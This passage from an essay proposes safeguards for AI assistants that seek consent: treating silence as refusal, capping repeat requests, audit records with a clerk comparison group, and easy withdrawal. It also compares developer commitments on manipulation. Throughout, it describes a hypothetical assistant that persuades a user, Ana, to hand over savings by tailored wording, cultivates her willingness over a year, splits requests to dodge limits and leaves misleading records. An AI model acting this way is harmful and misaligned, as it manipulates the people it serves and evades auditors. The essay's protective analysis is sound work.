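A persuader could exploit those exceptions by holding back a pension offer until the night it expires. The assistant should have to raise urgent offers as soon as it learns of them, and otherwise leave the subject alone until the delay ends.

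### 7. Treat silence as no

Defaults strongly affect what people do. Many more workers join a pension plan when their employer enrolls them automatically than when they have to sign up. Automatic enrollment may be good for their retirement, but its effect shows that failure to object is poor evidence of consent. Under EU data protection law, silence or a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. If people must actively accept an arrangement, some who want it will never get around to accepting it.

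A system that doesn't take silence as consent could still take a vague reply as a yes. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the most common messages were ordinary, cooperative ones such as "Ok thank you, that could be helpful." The researchers warn against treating ordinary engagement as consent to being persuaded. Ana should have to confirm the sum and the terms on a separate page, outside the chat.

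### 8. Limit repeat requests

An asker that can't improve its wording may get what it wants by asking again. If each fair request gave the assistant a fresh 40% chance of a yes, its chance of getting at least one yes from *n* requests would be

1 − 0.6ⁿ

The chance of at least one yes is 64% after two requests and 92% after five, so five fair requests would obtain consent slightly more often than the persuasive wording did. Real people change their answers less readily than this calculation assumes, because someone who has refused once is usually more likely to refuse again. But repeated requests can also wear them down.

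Under a limit of one request a year, a woman whose circumstances have changed would sometimes miss a good offer unless she raised the subject herself. The assistant could also get around the limit by dividing a large request into small ones, asking to manage $5,000 this month and $20,000 the next, so the limit should apply to every request that leads toward the same arrangement.

Smith and colleagues also propose that a refusal should change the system's behavior. The system might drop its aim or hand the conversation to an agent without the same incentive. People would then not have to resist the same persuader repeatedly.

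### 9. Keep records and audit them

The AI system asking for consent should keep a record of its forecasts, the alternatives it considered, the messages it sent and the company's instructions. In the October experiment, a record of the chatbot's plans worked where reading its replies had failed. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since an auditor might have to read a year of Ana's conversations.

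Auditors also need a check that works even if the system's records are misleading. They could have a clerk make a standard request to a randomly chosen group of customers, in place of the system's request. If 45% agree with the clerk and 80% with the system, the auditors should find out why, even if the system's records look fine. With 1,000 customers in each group, even a 5-point gap would rarely arise by chance.

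The comparison can't detect a desire that the assistant cultivated beforehand, since customers would also have that desire when dealing with the clerk. Auditors would need another comparison group made up of similar people who had never used the assistant.

### 10. Allow withdrawal

A right to withdraw lets people take back their consent when they notice something they missed. Withdrawing may force the asker to unwind investments, and it can't undo an operation. Low cancellation rates suggest that many people won't use the right.

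A company can formally give customers the right to cancel and still have its assistant talk them out of using it. Ana should be able to cancel by pressing a button, without a conversation. Her permission could also expire every year unless she renews it, so that the arrangement can end even if she never notices a problem.

### What AI developers commit to

Whoever runs this procedure will usually depend on another company's model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should be forthright and non-manipulative, and influence that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong. This resembles Breakey's sunlight test, and a model that followed it would probably not have chosen Ana's wording on the basis of its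 90% forecast. Training a model toward a rule doesn't prove that it follows the rule, so others still have to test the model.

OpenAI commits in its *Model Spec* (2025) to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that commitments of this kind, its "red line principles", are unchanged. One of the new version's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

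In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model may consider what a user would think after learning more or deliberating longer, but shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made. This rule would stop an assistant from moving Ana's money because it was 90% sure she would agree. It may not stop the assistant from using that prediction to choose its words, although OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, told models to avoid steering users with an agenda.

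Mowshowitz also reports that the new version has models use what they know about a user silently or naturally where possible. That makes sense when a model recommends a restaurant, but when it asks for permission, it conflicts with the steps on personalization and disclosure.

OpenAI has published test prompts and results on how well its models follow the document. But OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that some of its commitments go beyond model behavior that anyone can measure directly. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion and manipulation before release and instead rely on terms of service and on monitoring how people use the models.

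Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead sets a level of capability that triggers precautions. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale." The company calls the level exploratory and treats manipulation as a risk of misuse. Manipulating one woman into handing over $200,000 would fall far short of severe scale.

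Google DeepMind assesses a new model before first releasing it outside the company. If the model has reached the level, the company prepares a safety case, an argued justification for releasing it, and an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments with human participants that measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The company may also consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, so its standard could loosen if its competitors' standards do.

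Anthropic's rule fits Ana's case best because it covers how a model treats one person. Google DeepMind's checks on manipulation are the most clearly specified. But the checks described here apply to models in general, and an assessor also needs to know how a particular company's assistant made a particular request. A developer's published rules can't replace the procedure, because nearly all the models Jiang and colleagues tested followed a company's sales instructions.

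### Ana's request, step by step

The table applies each step separately to Ana's original request and to the plain one that followed a year of preparation.

| Step | Would it have changed the outcome of the original request? | Would it have changed the outcome after the year of preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to ask | No, if she could cancel | Yes, if the rule barred a system that had prepared her |
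| Fixed wording | At least an even chance | No |
| No personalization, limited length and speed | Perhaps, though the assistant could still use whatever persuades most people | Only if the limits covered the whole year |
| Disclosure | Probably | Probably, if she saw the planning notes |
| Independent adviser | Perhaps | Perhaps, if the adviser saw the notes |
| Delay | Perhaps | Yes, if it lasted long enough |
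| Silence as no | No, because she answered | No, because she answered |
| Limit on requests | No, because it asked once | Only if hints counted as requests |
| Records and audit | No, but she would have evidence | No, but she would have evidence |
| Withdrawal | No, but she could leave | No, but she could leave |

The estimate for fixed wording is based on the earlier assumption that 45 of every 100 people like Ana would agree to a bank's standard form. Ninety would agree to the assistant's first wording, so at least 45 of those 90 would refuse the form. Disclosure would probably have worked too, since the choice of wording fails Breakey's sunlight test.

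A fixed wording would not have counteracted the year of preparation, because the assistant's final question was already plain. But six weeks without any mention of money would have let her willingness fall too low for her to agree, and she would have kept managing her own savings.
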